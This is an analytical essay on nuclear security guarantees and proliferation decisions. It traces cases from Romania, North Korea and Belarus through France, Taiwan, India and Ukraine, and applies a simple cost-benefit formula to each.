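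The Warsaw Pact set up a committee of defence ministers in 1969 but never had a counterpart to NATO's Nuclear Planning Group. West Germany had obtained a seat in that group while still deciding whether to sign the NPT. No Eastern European government could bargain this way, because none could plausibly threaten to build a bomb.

The Soviet Union exported reactors on terms that kept its Eastern European allies from using them to make nuclear weapons. Szalontai and Radchenko point out in *North Korea's Efforts to Acquire Nuclear Technology and Nuclear Weapons* (2006) that these reactors ran on Soviet fuel and made plutonium that was hard to use in weapons. Moscow controlled the whole fuel cycle, from supply to disposal. East Germany, Czechoslovakia, Hungary and Bulgaria got nuclear power stations on these terms.

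These reactors rewarded allies for obedience in general, so they were only partly compensation for forgoing nuclear weapons. Vietnam joined the NPT in 1982 and asked for a power station the following year, but Moscow turned it down. Cuba refused to sign the treaty, yet the Soviet Union agreed in 1976 to build two reactors there. Szalontai and Radchenko conclude that a country's technological development and political loyalty counted for at least as much as its attitude to the NPT.

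### Romania: dissent inside the alliance

Of the countries that stayed in the Warsaw Pact, Romania strayed furthest from Moscow. Soviet troops had left in 1958, and Moscow had no nuclear depots there. In October 1963 the Romanian foreign minister, Corneliu Mănescu, privately told the American secretary of state, Dean Rusk, that Moscow had not consulted Romania before putting missiles in Cuba. He said that Romania would stay neutral if such an action led to nuclear war, and asked the United States not to target it. The source is a later account by Raymond Garthoff, then a State Department official. Romania evidently saw the Soviet nuclear umbrella as a source of danger. Sukin found a similar fear in her experiment on South Koreans.

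Western newspapers reported in 1966 that Romania was demanding a say in any use of nuclear weapons by the Warsaw Pact. If Romania did make this demand, it did not succeed. In 1980 it refused to sign a statute that placed the allied armies under Soviet command in wartime.

Moscow used nuclear technology as leverage over Romania, but with less success than elsewhere. Romania asked for a nuclear power station in 1965 and did not get one, so it turned to Britain, the United States and Canada. In 1968 it issued a joint communiqué with North Korea in which the two hinted at their shared annoyance with Moscow. Romania started building a Canadian-designed plant at Cernavodă in 1980, and two years later the Soviet Union signed a contract to build it another. Once Romania had found a different supplier, Moscow had little reason to keep refusing.

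Romania ratified the NPT in 1970 but breached its inspection agreement under Nicolae Ceaușescu. After his overthrow in 1989, the new government told international inspectors that a laboratory had secretly separated about a tenth of a gram of plutonium in 1985, far less than the several kilograms a bomb needs. Ceaușescu had also boasted in 1989 that Romania was technically able to make nuclear weapons. The plutonium work suggests that he wanted to keep the option open, but it does not show that he was close to a bomb. The episode fits the view that Soviet control, more than Soviet protection, kept the other Eastern Europeans from trying, since Romania had the most freedom from Moscow and was also the one that experimented.

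### North Korea: protection lost in 1990

The Soviet Union signed an alliance treaty with North Korea in July 1961. As in its treaty with China, it promised help with all the means at its disposal. North Korea was interested in nuclear weapons almost from the start. In August 1962 the Soviet ambassador told the foreign minister, Pak Song-ch'ol, about a proposed non-proliferation treaty. Pak asked who could impose such a treaty on countries that might already be working on nuclear weapons, and objected that the Americans had a large stockpile while "we are to be forbidden even to think about" making them. When a Soviet specialist warned that North Korea's economy could not bear the cost, his North Korean hosts assured him that the workers would agree to work without pay for several years.

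Moscow still helped North Korea build a research reactor in the 1960s. Szalontai and Radchenko attribute this largely to rivalry with China, which could not offer the same help. The Soviet government told its specialists to reveal no more than necessary, partly because it suspected that North Korea would pass information to Beijing. It refused requests for a nuclear power station through the 1960s and 1970s. In 1976 North Korean diplomats falsely told Hungarian colleagues that their country already had nuclear missiles, and the claim made Moscow even less willing to help.

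North Korea later built its own reactor at Yongbyon, which began operating in 1986. The reactor ran on natural uranium, so it did not need Soviet fuel, and it was well suited to making plutonium for weapons. Hungarian diplomats had concluded in 1979 that North Korea was secretly planning a bomb.

On 12 December 1985 North Korea joined the NPT, and about two weeks later the Soviet Union agreed to build it a nuclear power station. Radchenko (2015), in *Russia's Policy in the Run-Up to the First North Korean Nuclear Crisis*, says that Moscow made the reactors conditional on accession. But a Hungarian report cited in his earlier study with Szalontai shows that the two sides had practically settled the terms in February. Moscow wanted better relations with North Korea and had probably decided to help before it obtained the signature, though in both accounts it pressed for accession. The deal therefore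 looks like compensation, but Moscow offered electricity and no new promise of protection. The deal also did little to restrain North Korea, which waited until January 1992 to sign the inspection agreement that the NPT required, and the Soviet reactors were never finished.

By then the alliance had collapsed. In 1986 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, gave his word as a communist that Moscow would not establish political relations with South Korea. In September 1990 he flew to Pyongyang to say that it was about to do so. Kim Il-sung refused to see him, and Shevardnadze received a memorandum instead. According to Aleksandr Kapto, the last Soviet ambassador to North Korea, North Korea stated in it that recognition of Seoul would by itself annul the 1961 treaty. North Korea would then have to develop weapons to counter the American ones in South Korea, and would leave the NPT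 (Kapto 1996, *Excerpts from Recollections by the Former Soviet Ambassador in North Korea*).

The Soviet Union recognised South Korea anyway, and in 1991 Seoul granted it a credit of about $3 billion. That September a Russian deputy foreign minister, Georgii Kunadze, told the North Korean ambassador that Russia might stop work on the power station, end military cooperation and cut off oil unless North Korea accepted inspections. Russia let the 1961 treaty lapse in 1996. Radchenko describes this approach as all stick and no carrot, and thinks it may have made the nuclear crisis that followed worse. Moscow was also using up its leverage, as it had with China in 1960, because a government has little left to fear from a guarantor that has already withdrawn its protection and most of its aid.

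North Korea's warning in 1990 is the most explicit statement by any ally in these cases that it would build nuclear weapons to replace a lost guarantee. But the loss of Soviet protection cannot explain why the programme began, because the reactor at Yongbyon was already running and North Korea's interest in weapons went back almost 30 years. The warning was also a bargaining move, made while North Korea still hoped to change Moscow's mind. In 1991 the United States removed its nuclear weapons from South Korea, which largely eliminated the reason North Korea had given in the memorandum for building its own, but North Korea continued the programme.

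Losing Soviet protection may still explain why North Korea went on to build a bomb. Radchenko argues that Kim's intention to build one was "not solid and irreversible" before the 1990s, and the agreements he signed with Seoul and the inspectors in 1991 and 1992 partly support this, though he may have signed them only to gain time. Most likely, Soviet protection never removed North Korea's wish for a bomb, but losing that protection, along with subsidised oil and modern weapons, made the bomb much more valuable to a frightened government.

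Renewed Russian protection has not led North Korea to give up its nuclear weapons. 38 North's *Tracing Russian Linkages in North Korea’s Expanding Nuclear Complex* (2026) cites estimates of upwards of 50 North Korean warheads and describes cooperation with Russia since the invasion of Ukraine as resembling a full military alliance. An ally that already has an arsenal gives up far more by disarming than it would have by never building one, and Moscow has already withdrawn its protection from North Korea once.

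### Russian weapons in Belarus

In March 2023 President Vladimir Putin announced that Russia would station tactical nuclear weapons in Belarus, and in June he said the first warheads had arrived. Russia supplied Iskander missiles and helped adapt Belarusian aircraft to carry nuclear bombs, but Putin said Russia would keep control of the weapons, as the United States does in Europe. The number of warheads in Belarus is not publicly known. In November 2024 Russia revised its nuclear doctrine to allow a nuclear response to a conventional attack that critically threatened Belarus.

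The revised Russian doctrine fits the usual definition of extended deterrence, but Rühle notes that analysts do not consider Russia's nuclear arrangements with Belarus extended deterrence, because Belarus seems to have little say in them. That test is doubtful, since South Korea had hardly any say in American nuclear planning before 2023 and few people denied that it was under the American umbrella. A stronger objection is that the weapons may do more for Russian strategy than for Belarusian security. Russia used Belarusian territory to invade Ukraine in 2022, and missiles in Belarus bring more of Poland and the Baltic states within range.

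The Belarusian president, Alexander Lukashenko, offered to host Russian nuclear weapons as early as 2021, and he may value them as a sign that Moscow will keep him in power. They are not compensation for forgoing a bomb, because Belarus had no weapons programme to give up. It had sent the last of the Soviet warheads on its territory to Russia by the end of 1996, more than a quarter of a century before the Russian weapons arrived.

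## France and Taiwan: a guarantee distrusted and a guarantee withdrawn

France and Taiwan each had a defence treaty with the United States when they began working towards nuclear weapons. France tested a bomb in 1960 and kept American protection. Taiwan never finished one of its own, although Washington let their treaty expire in 1980. These results are the opposite of what one would expect if protection kept allies from building nuclear weapons.

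### How France came to build a bomb

French officials were preparing for nuclear weapons well before Charles de Gaulle returned to power in 1958. According to The National Interest's *The Story of How France Built Nuclear Weapons*, the cabinet authorised development in December 1954, seven months after the Viet Minh defeated the French army at Dien Bien Phu. But Richelson (2006), in *Intelligence and the French Nuclear Weapons Program*, finds no decision to build a weapon until after Guy Mollet's government fell in 1957. The accounts probably differ because ministers approved preparations for years without ordering a bomb.

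The Suez crisis sped up France's work on a bomb. In the autumn of 1956 France, Britain and Israel invaded Egypt after it nationalised the Suez Canal, but American and Soviet pressure forced them to withdraw. The historian Avner Cohen, interviewed for the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Postwar France*, calls the crisis "a major turning point". According to the Federation of American Scientists, France secretly set up a committee of atomic energy officials and senior officers on 5 December 1956, and the committee outlined a bomb programme two weeks later. On 11 April 1958 Prime Minister Félix Gaillard ordered a test. De Gaulle, who took office that June, made it a priority. On 13 February 1960, in the Algerian desert, France exploded a device about four times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb.

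French leaders learned from Suez that Washington might oppose them when French and American interests differed. The nuclear guarantee had not failed, because nobody had attacked France, but no promise to defend France could remove the risk of American opposition. A French bomb would not have removed it either. Britain already had nuclear weapons in 1956 and still had to withdraw, as Francis Perrin, one of the two heads of the French atomic energy commission, reminded de Gaulle in 1959.

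Security in Europe was a more direct motive. According to Lanoszka, Eisenhower's New Look convinced French commanders that Western Europe could not be defended without nuclear weapons, and that only countries with their own would have real influence on the alliance's plans. The second conclusion was partly about status, so security and status are hard to separate as motives, even in military documents.

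### What de Gaulle told Kennedy

In 1959 de Gaulle asked Eisenhower whether later presidents would "take the risk of devastating American cities" to keep Berlin, Brussels and Paris free. He made a similar argument to Kennedy during Kennedy's visit to Paris from 31 May to 2 June 1961. The U.S. Department of State's published record of their talk on NATO includes that argument, but not in the words often attributed to de Gaulle, who is said to have asked Kennedy whether he would trade New York for Paris.

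De Gaulle said that NATO's organisation rested on two facts of the late 1940s that were no longer true, the American nuclear monopoly and the weakness of Europe. He argued that because the Soviet Union could now destroy the United States, a president would find it extremely difficult to order a nuclear strike, above all if the Soviets attacked with conventional forces alone. The United States would use nuclear weapons only when it felt its own territory directly threatened. Kennedy answered that the defence of Europe and of the United States were the same thing. "Since you say so, Mr. President, I believe you," de Gaulle replied, but he asked whether anyone could be certain. He added that in Kennedy's place he would not know himself at what point he would use the weapons.

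Kennedy's best objection to de Gaulle's argument was that if the French could not trust an American bomb, the Germans had no more reason to trust a French one. De Gaulle replied that the Rhine was much narrower than the Atlantic. Proximity does make a guarantee more credible, but he had just said that France, too, would use its weapons only if its own territory were threatened. Macron's offer of forward deterrence to Germany faces the same objection.

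De Gaulle also argued that a country with strong military traditions would not accept having no defence of its own, and that the French would not obey a state that was not responsible for defending them. He partly blamed integrated command for the state of mind of the generals who had recently revolted against his government. He also wanted a higher rank for France. In September 1958 he had proposed that the United States, Britain and France form a three-power organisation, according to *De Gaulle's NATO Policy in Perspective* (1967). Even a fully credible American guarantee would not have met his demands for a national defence and a higher rank. In 1966 he withdrew France from NATO's integrated military command but kept it in the alliance.

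### A force to bring the Americans in

The first French nuclear force was too weak to replace American protection. In *Unfit for purpose*, Pelopidas and Philippe (2020) use archives and technical data to reconstruct what it could do. In 1959 the air staff calculated that France would need about 40 bombers to destroy two Soviet cities as its share of a joint attack with the United States and Britain on 20 cities. To attack alone, it would need at least 316. France eventually had 40 bombs and 36 Mirage IV bombers in front-line squadrons. The aircraft could not reach Moscow, even with refuelling in flight.

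De Gaulle said deterring Russia required the ability to kill a quarter to a half of its people, roughly 30 to 60 million. One French bomb on a large Soviet city would have killed between 40,000 and 130,000 people. All 40 French bombs would therefore have killed about five million at most, even if every aircraft had got through.

In 1962, however, the French ambassador in Washington, Hervé Alphand, wrote that the French force was mostly meant to trigger the use of American weapons without consulting the Americans. De Gaulle told his minister Alain Peyrefitte in 1963 that it was "the starter". If France struck first, the Soviet Union might retaliate so widely that the United States would have to join in. The idea resembles Schelling's threat that leaves something to chance, except that the ally, not the guarantor, would start the process.

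Pelopidas and Philippe argue that the search for security cannot explain France's choices. They are right that the programme did not follow from a strategy. The air force ordered a prototype of its bomber a year before Gaillard ordered a test, and officials continued the programme after Perrin had warned de Gaulle of "a dangerous illusion of force and independence". But building a force to make American help more likely is still a security policy, even if a reckless one, and frightened governments sometimes buy poor weapons. Distrust of Washington was probably the best argument for the programme, but the wish for status and the momentum of the atomic and aircraft industries would have kept it going even if France had distrusted Washington much less.

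### Why Washington did not stop France

The United States had few ways to punish France for building nuclear weapons. France had depended on American aid just after the war, but from 1950 to 1973 its economy grew about twice as fast as Britain's. By 1965 it was converting surplus dollars into gold, which put pressure on the dollar. Lanoszka thinks France's strength explains why Washington could not use the economic levers that worked on weaker allies.

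Threatening to abandon France would not have worked either. Kennedy had told de Gaulle that losing Europe's resources and manpower to an enemy would mean certain defeat for the United States. American forces could hardly defend West Germany while leaving France, which lay behind it, to the Soviets.

DefenceTalk reported that three presidents refused nuclear cooperation with France, partly because they feared a French bomb would lead the Germans to want one. In August 1963 Under Secretary of State George Ball argued against assistance in a memorandum to Kennedy, *A Further Nuclear Offer to General De Gaulle*. The United States nevertheless sold France the 12 tanker aircraft that refuelled its bombers. President Nixon concluded that he could not stop the programme, and *New Revelations in US-French Nuclear Cooperation* (Tertrais, 2011) dates his decision to help to 1970. American law barred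 direct assistance, so officials offered "negative guidance", telling French scientists whether their work was heading in the right direction.

Britain gave up more of its independence. It decided to build a bomb in 1947 because it remembered fighting Germany alone in 1940 and was convinced that a great power needed one. It tested its first in 1952, but its own missile projects disappointed and its economy was weak. After Washington cancelled Skybolt, Britain accepted American Polaris missiles for its submarines, and it still uses American missiles. It makes its own warheads and can fire without American permission. In the 1960s Ball wanted to use Britain's shortage of money to end the force, but President Johnson refused because he needed British help elsewhere. Britain therefore kept both its bomb and American protection, and Washington gained some influence over the British force.

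### Taiwan's reactor and the pressure of 1976–78

Taiwan, governed by the Chinese Nationalists under Chiang Kai-shek, had been an American treaty ally since 1954. According to Thinking Taiwan's *Taiwan's Nuclear History*, China's first nuclear test in 1964 strengthened the view in Taiwan that American deterrence might not prevent a nuclear attack. Chiang also expected Washington to seek better relations with Beijing. By June 1966 the American embassy had heard that he was pursuing a bomb against the advice of his vice minister of defence, who thought it impractical and beyond Taiwan's means.

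The programme began in earnest in 1967. Canada sold Taiwan a research reactor that started up in 1973 and could produce at least ten kilograms of plutonium a year, enough for about two bombs. Like South Korea in the same years, Taiwan still needed a plant to extract the plutonium, and it approached several European companies. In 1973 Bonn, at Washington's urging, made a West German firm cancel its contract.

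A Taiwanese bomb mattered to Washington because, as Burr (2007) explains in *U.S. Opposed Taiwanese Bomb during 1970s*, it could have damaged Nixon's new relationship with Beijing and, at worst, tested the American guarantee. A 1972 intelligence estimate concluded that Taiwan intended to develop the ability to make and test a nuclear device, but would probably not go on to build weapons because doing so might provoke China and alienate the United States.

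In September 1976 U.S. Ambassador Leonard Unger demanded that Taiwan stop all reprocessing work. Taiwan promised in writing to do so, but within four months Washington learned that Taiwan's nuclear institute was in touch with a Dutch firm about the technology. In early 1977 an inspector found an unmonitored exit from the reactor's fuel pond. The Carter administration then demanded that Taiwan suspend the reactor, end work on enrichment and heavy water, and hand over its plutonium. Premier Chiang Ching-kuo, Chiang Kai-shek's son, gave in that April. Taiwan closed a laboratory that could have separated small amounts of plutonium and shut down the reactor, telling most of the institute's staff that the shutdown was routine maintenance.

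The following year American experts suspected Taiwan of secretly working on uranium enrichment. Chiang complained that Washington was treating Taiwan "in a fashion which few other countries would tolerate", but again promised not to develop nuclear weapons. Lanoszka treats the enrichment work as another secret programme that Washington uncovered, but the declassified documents are less definite. An American briefing from about September 1978 found no evidence of a weapons programme, though it recommended close scrutiny of some research.

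Washington offered no firmer protection in exchange for any of these promises. Unger had warned in February 1977 that Taiwan's nuclear decisions would probably depend on how secure it felt, and that the United States was expected to break off relations. It did so in January 1979, when it recognised Beijing, and the defence treaty expired a year later. The Taiwan Relations Act of 1979 provided for arms sales but was a weaker commitment than the treaty. That January a senior Taiwanese official argued at a defence symposium for developing nuclear weapons, saying "we need not keep the promise strictly and suffer." Others at the meeting opposed him. When American inspectors returned in May, they found the nuclear institute's staff highly cooperative.

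### The renewed programme and its closure

The cooperation did not last. In 1985 General Hau Pei-tsun ordered the institute to be able to produce nuclear weapons within three to six months of a decision to do so, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Taiwan’s Former Nuclear Weapons Program*. The military thought it could hold out against a Chinese attack for no longer than that. Taiwan planned to rely on computer simulations and tests with conventional explosives, because a nuclear test on a small island would be noticed. An attack aircraft would have carried the weapon in a modified fuel tank. Taiwan also began building a fairly large secret plant to separate plutonium.

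Chang Hsien-yi, the institute's deputy director, was passing information to the CIA. He feared that the programme might cause a war with China. In January 1988 he and his family disappeared while on holiday and resettled in the United States. Washington was already worried that Hau might seize power when President Chiang Ching-kuo died and order the weapons built. It now insisted that Taiwan close the reactor and the unfinished plant, and threatened to stop supplying the reactor's heavy water. Taiwan had not yet separated any plutonium in the plant. Workers filled it with 50 truckloads of concrete, most of the island's output for a day.

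President Lee Teng-hui briefly raised the subject of nuclear weapons again in July 1995, after China fired missiles into the sea near Taiwan, but later said that his country could develop them but would not. In *The Changing Global Politics of Nuclear Weapons*, Hunter sees no sign that Taiwan will seek them now.

### Separating protection from pressure

Taiwan gave in because it depended on the United States for much more than the treaty. According to the Institute for Science and International Security, if Taiwan had defied the United States, it would have lost reactor fuel and imports vital to its industry and defence, and been more exposed to China. The institute concludes that a country may give up a weapons programme even if its security problem remains unsolved. Lanoszka puts more weight on intelligence, because Taiwan resumed suspect work after being threatened with sanctions and stopped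 only when the Americans found out.

The earlier condition for forgoing a bomb, pG + S ≥ N − C, needs one addition to cover both cases. It assumes that an ally that builds a bomb loses the guarantee. Suppose instead that r is the chance, in the ally's eyes, that the guarantor would still defend it afterwards. The ally then forgoes the bomb if

(p − r)G + S ≥ N − C

With the same invented numbers as before (N = 80, C = 30, G = 60, S = 8), the right side is 50. France could expect the same American protection with or without a bomb, so p and r were about equal and the first term is close to zero. The left side is therefore only about 8, and France builds. France would build even if p were 100%, so de Gaulle's doubts, even if sincere, are not needed to explain the decision. If a French bomb could drag the Americans into a war, r was higher than p, and the guarantee became a small reason to build.

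Taiwan could not count on protection if it defied Washington, so r is zero here. If the end of the treaty cut p to 20%, the left side is 20 and Taiwan builds unless C rises from 30 to at least 60. American penalties would have to add the other 30, which they would do only if Taiwan expected to be caught. If detection would bring penalties worth 50, Taiwan is deterred once it puts the chance of detection at 60% or more. Lanoszka and the institute are both partly right, because dependence made the penalties large and inspectors and informants made them likely. Taiwan's repeated attempts suggest that its leaders often thought they could avoid detection.

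These two cases count against the simple claim that guarantees cause restraint. France supports the earlier point that a guarantee does little to restrain an ally that would be defended even if it built nuclear weapons. Taiwan started its nuclear programme while it had a defence treaty with the United States, and pressure stopped its renewed programme after the treaty had ended. Protection may still have had some effect, because Taiwan in the 1980s could hope for some American help in a war and would have risked losing it by building nuclear weapons.

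The United States kept supplying Taiwan with arms and reactor fuel after ending their defence treaty, whereas the Soviet Union had stopped supplying China. Washington could therefore still stop Taiwan's nuclear weapons programme in 1988. But it had done nothing in the meantime to reduce Taiwan's fear of China, so it had to keep monitoring Taiwan.

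## India and Ukraine: states left outside the alliances

India and Ukraine were not in a nuclear-armed alliance when they had to decide whether to join the NPT. India sought protection from both superpowers but did not get the promise it wanted, and it refused to sign. Ukraine joined in 1994 in return for written assurances from three nuclear powers, and one of them, Russia, invaded it 20 years later. Both cases are relevant to an old complaint that the treaty is unfair to states with neither nuclear weapons nor a protector.

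### The charge of nuclear apartheid

The NPT reserves the status of nuclear-weapon state for countries that exploded a nuclear device before 1967. Five had done so, and no other country can qualify. The Hudson Institute's *Haves and Have Nots* suggests that the treaty may be unique in history, because it sets a general legal norm against the spread of a weapon while in practice legitimising some powers' possession of it. The treaty was due to run for 25 years, but in 1995 its parties indefinitely extended both the treaty and its division between nuclear-weapon states and all others.

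In the 1960s, Indian diplomats used the phrase "atomic apartheid" to object to a proposal that the nuclear powers sell other countries the use of nuclear explosives for peaceful purposes, according to *NPT@50* by IDSA, a defence institute in New Delhi. After India's nuclear tests of May 1998, Jaswant Singh, an adviser to the Indian prime minister, applied the charge to the whole system of five recognised nuclear powers. In *Against Nuclear Apartheid*, Singh (1998) asked why Indian nuclear weapons would be dangerous if such weapons made those five powers more secure.

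The comparison with apartheid is loose, since states join the NPT by choice and may leave at three months' notice, while black South Africans never consented to the laws that ruled them. But the inequality is real, and the treaty makes up for it only a little, by offering non-nuclear states civilian nuclear technology and a promise of negotiations towards disarmament. Nye (2005) argues that this promise can require prompt disarmament only if disarming would make the world more stable, which he thought it would not yet do.

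Defenders of the treaty can also argue that it reduced West Germany's and Japan's security less than it seems to, because American nuclear weapons protected both countries. The treaty's text does not provide for this protection, and the argument applies only to states that received it.

### India's search for a guarantee

China defeated India in a border war in 1962 and tested a nuclear weapon in October 1964. Two days after the test, President Johnson promised nations that did not seek nuclear weapons "strong support" against nuclear blackmail. India wanted a firmer commitment. In April 1967 L.K. Jha, secretary to Prime Minister Indira Gandhi, visited Moscow, Paris, Washington and London. The Wilson Center's *Draft reply starred question no 341*, an answer prepared for the Indian parliament, describes the subject of his talks as the security of a country with no nuclear weapons and no alliance.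 India was non-aligned, so it wanted a promise from both superpowers without joining either side.

Jha (1967), in *Telegram from L.K. Jha, 'Nuclear Security'*, reported asking for a guarantee that covered nuclear threats as well as attacks and came from at least the United States and the Soviet Union. He wanted the guarantors to act as soon as a threat began to develop and, if an attack came, to help first and consult the Security Council afterwards. He also wanted them to help whatever the merits of the dispute, which would have required them to protect India even if it had started the quarrel.

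Moscow revised its first draft to meet two of India's objections, but Jha still found it weak. Under the new draft, the nuclear-armed permanent members of the Security Council "will have to act immediately", whereas Jha wanted the Soviet Union to say that it would act. The new draft also mentioned the NPT, which the first had not. The American draft of a UN resolution did not specify what the nuclear powers would do. Secretary of State Dean Rusk wanted to avoid anything that needed new Senate approval. Jha then combined the texts into a draft that committed the American government to "counter and nullify" a nuclear threat. The Soviet foreign ministry rejected it without giving specific objections.

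Later that year, according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, American officials persuaded the Indian deputy prime minister, Morarji Desai, that a joint guarantee was impractical. The United States had at one point seemed ready to agree to one, but the Soviet Union had refused.

Jha understood why the drafts were vague. He thought both superpowers would undoubtedly take the strongest possible action if China attacked India in the near future, "guarantee or no guarantee", but that a promise to help any country, at any time and in any circumstances, would have to be much weaker. He also warned that no legal wording could be foolproof, because a guarantor could always find an excuse for delay.

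His first point also weakened the case for signing the NPT. If India could expect help anyway, a guarantee conditional on signing would add little, much as American protection gave France little reason to forgo a bomb. The guarantee also would not have covered another conventional war like that of 1962. India also wanted more than protection. According to Frontline, an Indian magazine, the scientist Vikram Sarabhai told Defence Secretary McNamara that India was reluctant to give up the option of a bomb unless disarmament came next.

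### Resolutions 255 and 984

The Security Council adopted Resolution 255 on 19 June 1968, a week after the General Assembly had endorsed the NPT. The Council recognised that nuclear aggression against a non-nuclear state, or the threat of it, would require the Council, and above all its nuclear-armed permanent members, to act immediately under the UN Charter. This language was close to the Soviet wording that Jha had found too weak. The Council also welcomed certain states' intention to provide or support immediate assistance to any non-nuclear party to the treaty that suffered such an attack or threat, and it reaffirmed the right of self-defence.

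Ten members voted for the resolution and none against. Algeria, Brazil, France, India and Pakistan abstained. India would have had to sign the NPT to benefit from the promised assistance, and any permanent member could veto action by the Council. The government in Taiwan held China's seat in 1968, but Beijing took it over in 1971. The country India feared most could then veto any help from the Council.

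India did not sign the treaty. Sarkar (2014), in *The Making of a ‘Ship-to-Mouth’ Nuclear Power*, interprets the refusal as a tacit decision in favour of the bomb, and criticises Washington for waiting passively because it believed India would go nuclear anyway. Joshi, using Indian archives, finds that India did not decide on a full weapons programme in 1968. Joshi's finding fits later events better, since India tested one device in 1974 and did not test again for 24 years. India was probably keeping its options open, as Sarabhai had told McNamara it would.

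A firmer guarantee might have delayed the first Indian test, but it probably would not have kept India non-nuclear permanently. Singh lists the lack of guarantees among India's reasons for acting, but he was defending the 1998 tests, and he also calls nuclear weapons an international "currency" of power. India, like China, wanted a status that no guarantor could provide. It eventually received one of the treaty's rewards without joining, when the American Congress approved a civil nuclear agreement with India in 2008 (Stimson Center, *India and NPT After 50 Years*, 2018).

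In April 1995, a month before the NPT's extension, the Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 984. For the first time, all five nuclear-weapon states gave assurances to the treaty's non-nuclear parties. China promised unconditionally not to use nuclear weapons against them. The other four made the same promise, with an exception for any state that joined a nuclear-armed power in attacking them or their allies. The Council also raised the possibility of medical, technical and humanitarian help for victims, and of measures on compensation, but the five states' assurances included no promise to defend a country under attack.

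### The weapons on Ukrainian soil

When the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, more than 4,500 of its nuclear weapons were in Ukraine. They made up the world's third-largest arsenal. The short-range weapons had gone to Russia by May 1992, leaving about 1,900 strategic warheads, 176 intercontinental missiles, 44 bombers and hundreds of air-launched cruise missiles. Ukraine's parliament had declared in 1990, before independence, that the country would be non-nuclear. The Chernobyl disaster of 1986 had turned many Ukrainians against nuclear technology and against Moscow.

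Accounts differ on who could have launched the missiles. *The Disintegration of the USSR and the Fate of the Soviet Nuclear Arsenal* (Pifer, Sinovets and colleagues, 2025) reviews a history by Mariana Budjeryn, a Harvard researcher. By her account, Moscow controlled the launch system. Ukraine's president, Leonid Kravchuk, had a hotline for consultation and asked specialists for a "blocking button", but they could not make one work. He could prevent a launch only if the general commanding the missile army in Ukraine chose to consult him.

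Ukrainian officials, however, told Steven Pifer, an American diplomat who took part in the negotiations, that launching the missiles required Kravchuk's order as well as Moscow's. Retired Russian officers also told Pifer that Ukrainian personnel alone had guarded the warheads in storage, but Budjeryn suggests that a Russian directorate controlled the storage sites. Even in the account most favourable to Ukraine, Kravchuk could have stopped a launch but not ordered one by himself.

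Ukraine might eventually have been able to use the Soviet warheads on its territory. *Time* reported that senior Russian officers in the early 1990s thought Ukraine would need six months to a year to break the launch codes. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's nukeless fate* gives a Western estimate of 12 to 18 months for full operational control. The Kyiv Independent cites a 1990s estimate of five to seven years for restoring Ukraine's nuclear potential. These estimates are compatible because breaking the codes would have let Ukraine use the ageing warheads but not replace them.

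In 1992 Ukrainian members of parliament began to claim that Ukraine owned the nuclear weapons on its territory and was a "temporary nuclear power". Russian officials answered that the NPT recognised only two categories, the five nuclear-weapon states and everyone else, and that Ukraine was not among the five. The United States also wanted Russia to be the Soviet Union's only nuclear successor. Budjeryn (2022) argues that the treaty's rules on who could legitimately possess nuclear weapons contributed more to disarmament than most accounts acknowledge. In Ukraine's case, the treaty's division between nuclear and non-nuclear states, which critics call apartheid, helped decide which former Soviet republic could keep nuclear weapons.

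### What the Budapest Memorandum promised

Most of the bargain was about money and fuel. In a joint statement of January 1994, Ukraine agreed to send the warheads to Russia for destruction. Russia would compensate Ukraine for their uranium with fuel for its power stations, and the United States would pay for dismantling the missiles, silos and bombers. The National Security Archive's *The Budapest Memorandum 1994 After 30 Years* (2024) adds international standing and the forgiveness of oil and gas debts, and concludes that the trade was very much in Ukraine's interest.

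Ukraine also wanted security guarantees. The United Nations' *Memorandum on security assurances in connection with Ukraine’s accession to the Treaty* (1994) contains the text that Ukraine, Russia, Britain and the United States signed in Budapest on 5 December 1994. The three nuclear powers reaffirmed commitments to:

- respect Ukraine's independence, sovereignty and existing borders;
- refrain from force or the threat of force against it, except in self-defence or as the UN Charter allows;
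- refrain from economic coercion;
- seek immediate Security Council action to help Ukraine if it suffered aggression, or a threat of aggression, "in which nuclear weapons are used";
- not use nuclear weapons against it, with an exception like the one in Resolution 984;
- consult if a question arose about these commitments.

No signatory of the Budapest Memorandum promised to defend Ukraine. The signatories had to go to the Security Council only in cases of nuclear aggression, and Russia could veto anything the Council proposed. In *When Ukraine Traded Nuclear Weapons for Security Assurances* (Giacomo 2022), Budjeryn says the clauses were basically copied from older documents and only the promise to consult was new.

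*Budapest Memorandum Myths* (2024), from Stanford University's research centre CISAC, explains that the Americans insisted on "assurances" because "guarantees" implied a commitment to use military force. The Senate would probably not have approved a guarantee anyway. The equally valid Ukrainian and Russian versions use a word in their titles that normally means "guarantees", which helps explain why many Ukrainians later felt cheated, though the title adds no obligation to the text. When Ukrainian negotiators asked what would happen if Russia broke its commitments, American officials said that the United States would act but would not send troops.

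The earlier condition for forgoing a bomb, pG + S ≥ N − C, helps explain why Ukraine disarmed and India did not. For a state without a guarantee, pG is about zero. With the same invented numbers as before (N = 80, C = 30, S = 8), that state builds a bomb, because 8 is less than 50. Fuel, debt relief and Western loans might have raised Ukraine's S to 20, and a collapsing economy and the threat of isolation might have raised its C to 65. The left side is then 20 and the right side 15, so Ukraine gives up its weapons even without protection. For India, both the benefits of signing the NPT and the risks of refusing were smaller. Jha had met pressure to join only in Moscow, not in Washington, London or Paris.

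### The invasions and the missing bomb

Russia seized Crimea in early 2014 and started a war in eastern Ukraine. On 5 March 2014, the American and British foreign ministers met in Paris for the consultation that the memorandum provided for. Their Russian counterpart, Sergey Lavrov, was in Paris but did not attend. Russia launched a full-scale invasion in February 2022. By the end of 2024 the United States had given Ukraine well over $100 billion in military and financial aid, which CISAC considers consistent with what American officials had said in 1993–94. *Nonproliferation and strategic stability as US extended nuclear deterrence erodes* (van Hooft, 2026) reports that President Trump's administration ended its aid in 2025. Ukraine's foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, later said that his country no longer trusted "empty pledges" (Euromaidan Press, *We do not trust empty pledges anymore*).

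Many Ukrainians now think that keeping the nuclear weapons would have prevented the war. Yurii Kostenko, who led the pro-nuclear group in parliament, argued at the time that even weapons Ukraine could not fire made it safer. Russia's arsenal is the best evidence that nuclear weapons would have helped Ukraine, because fear of escalation has kept Western troops out of the war.

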